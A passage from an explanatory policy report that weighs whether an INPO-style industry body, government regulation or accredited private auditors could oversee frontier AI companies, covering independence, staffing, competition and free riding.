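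INPO's members pay for it, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, yet it has not had those agencies' reputation for leniency. One reason may be that a lenient grade can hurt the utilities themselves. A utility with an undeserved 1, INPO's top grade, still owns a dangerous reactor, and the other utilities share the damage if it melts down. A bank that sold a bad bond with a good rating, by contrast, had passed the risk on to the buyer. AI companies fall somewhere in between. A model that breaks into other companies' systems harms its developer's reputation, but if a terrorist used one to make a weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer.

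Political control of the supervisor could also be a problem. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing in place of a regulator that the White House controls. Because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas would protect independence by giving members from outside the industry a majority on the private body's board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Each design limits political interference, but a supervisor with less power over the private body also poses less of a threat to it.

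### Keeping government as the regulator

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government set minimum standards for AI companies' safety frameworks, examine the companies and impose every penalty, with no self-regulation by the industry. The rules would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun or completed training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only the largest training runs reach.

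Private inspectors could join later, in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one accredited private inspector, whom the company chooses, both examine the company.
3. Two private inspectors examine it, one chosen by the company and the other by the government.

The government would still conduct some of the examinations in every phase, and it alone would judge whether a company's framework was good enough. That guards against a repeat of 1982, when the NRC cut its special team inspections because of INPO. Inspectors' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, which partly addresses the credit-rating problem.

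The blueprint also covers models that a company uses only internally, so it could apply to the kind of testing accidents that export controls miss. In an emergency, officials could immediately halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. This power is closer to the NRC's power over a reactor than anything in Hassabis's voluntary stage is.

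Staffing may be the blueprint's weakest point. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. A private body could pay that. ARI would use special hiring authority, such as that of the national laboratories. If the regulator still could not hire people who understand the models, it would have trouble recognizing when a company had failed.

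### Four conditions behind the nuclear analogy

INPO grew up under conditions that frontier AI shares only in part.

| Condition | Nuclear power in INPO's early years | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed plant at a fixed site | Yes | Partly: training needs large data centers, but no license, and a finished model can be copied |
| Settled technology | Mostly | No |
| Little competition | Yes | No |
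| An existing regulator | Yes, the NRC | No licensing agency, though other federal powers can stop a model |

AI's lack of a fixed site matters less during training than afterward. Advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, which gives governments something to control. But researchers whom Hatz cites note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing a model's weights has no real nuclear parallel. An inspector would also learn little from visiting a data center and would need access to the model and the people who trained it.

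AI models change quickly, which makes them harder to test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls a pre-release audit a "moving target" and notes that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in aircraft or medicines. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings could become misleading within days or weeks, while INPO visits a plant about every two years. But INPO mostly examines how people run a plant, and their habits change more slowly than AI models do. INPO is therefore a better guide to inspecting an AI company than to testing its products.

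Competition is a more serious difference. Utilities in the 1980s could tell each other how to fix a pump without losing customers, but an AI company that explains a safety failure may reveal how its model works. Hassabis describes the labs as caught in an "extremely intense" race. Thomas sees one advantage in this, since each company will want the body to scrutinize its rivals. But some of those rivals are abroad. Unlike a utility in Ohio, OpenAI can lose customers to a Chinese competitor, and a US industry body could not make that competitor a member on the same terms.

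The lack of an AI regulator would matter most if INPO's authority does depend on the threat of federal regulation. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could stop a model, but it had no published safety standard that companies could meet to avoid such an order. An AI industry body therefore could not promise its members that following its advice would keep the government from intervening.

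### The best case for the analogy

INPO's founders had to bring together dozens of utilities, while only six companies signed the September accord. The smaller number is an advantage for frontier AI because six chief executives can meet often, notice who is falling behind and agree on a rule quickly.

A small group also has less trouble with free riding. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, each of ten companies would raise the chance of a law by 5 percentage points by ignoring a voluntary standard, and each would accept an effort of about 2.4. If six companies shared the same total risk, each would raise the chance by about 8.3 points and accept an effort of about 3.2. This is nearly a third more, but still far below the 7.7 they would accept if they acted as one.

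The companies also have a common reputation to protect. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), a utility executive explained INPO's success by saying that "we sink or swim together". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI faces similar risks, because a rare but highly publicized disaster at one company would damage them all. On this view, the differences in technology matter little. Fear of such a disaster united competing interests in nuclear power and could do the same in AI before a regulator exists.

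However, a body with few members has reason to be lenient with each of them. If one of six leaves, the body may lose a sixth of its income and much of its standing. Thomas would avoid the loss of income by charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers.

Even the argument from shared reputation relies on the NRC at one point. To show how INPO deals with a bad performer, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a case, probably Peach Bottom, in which INPO got a plant owner's two top executives fired by giving the NRC damaging information. An AI industry body could give the federal government similar information about a company, but no federal agency could respond by suspending the company's license.
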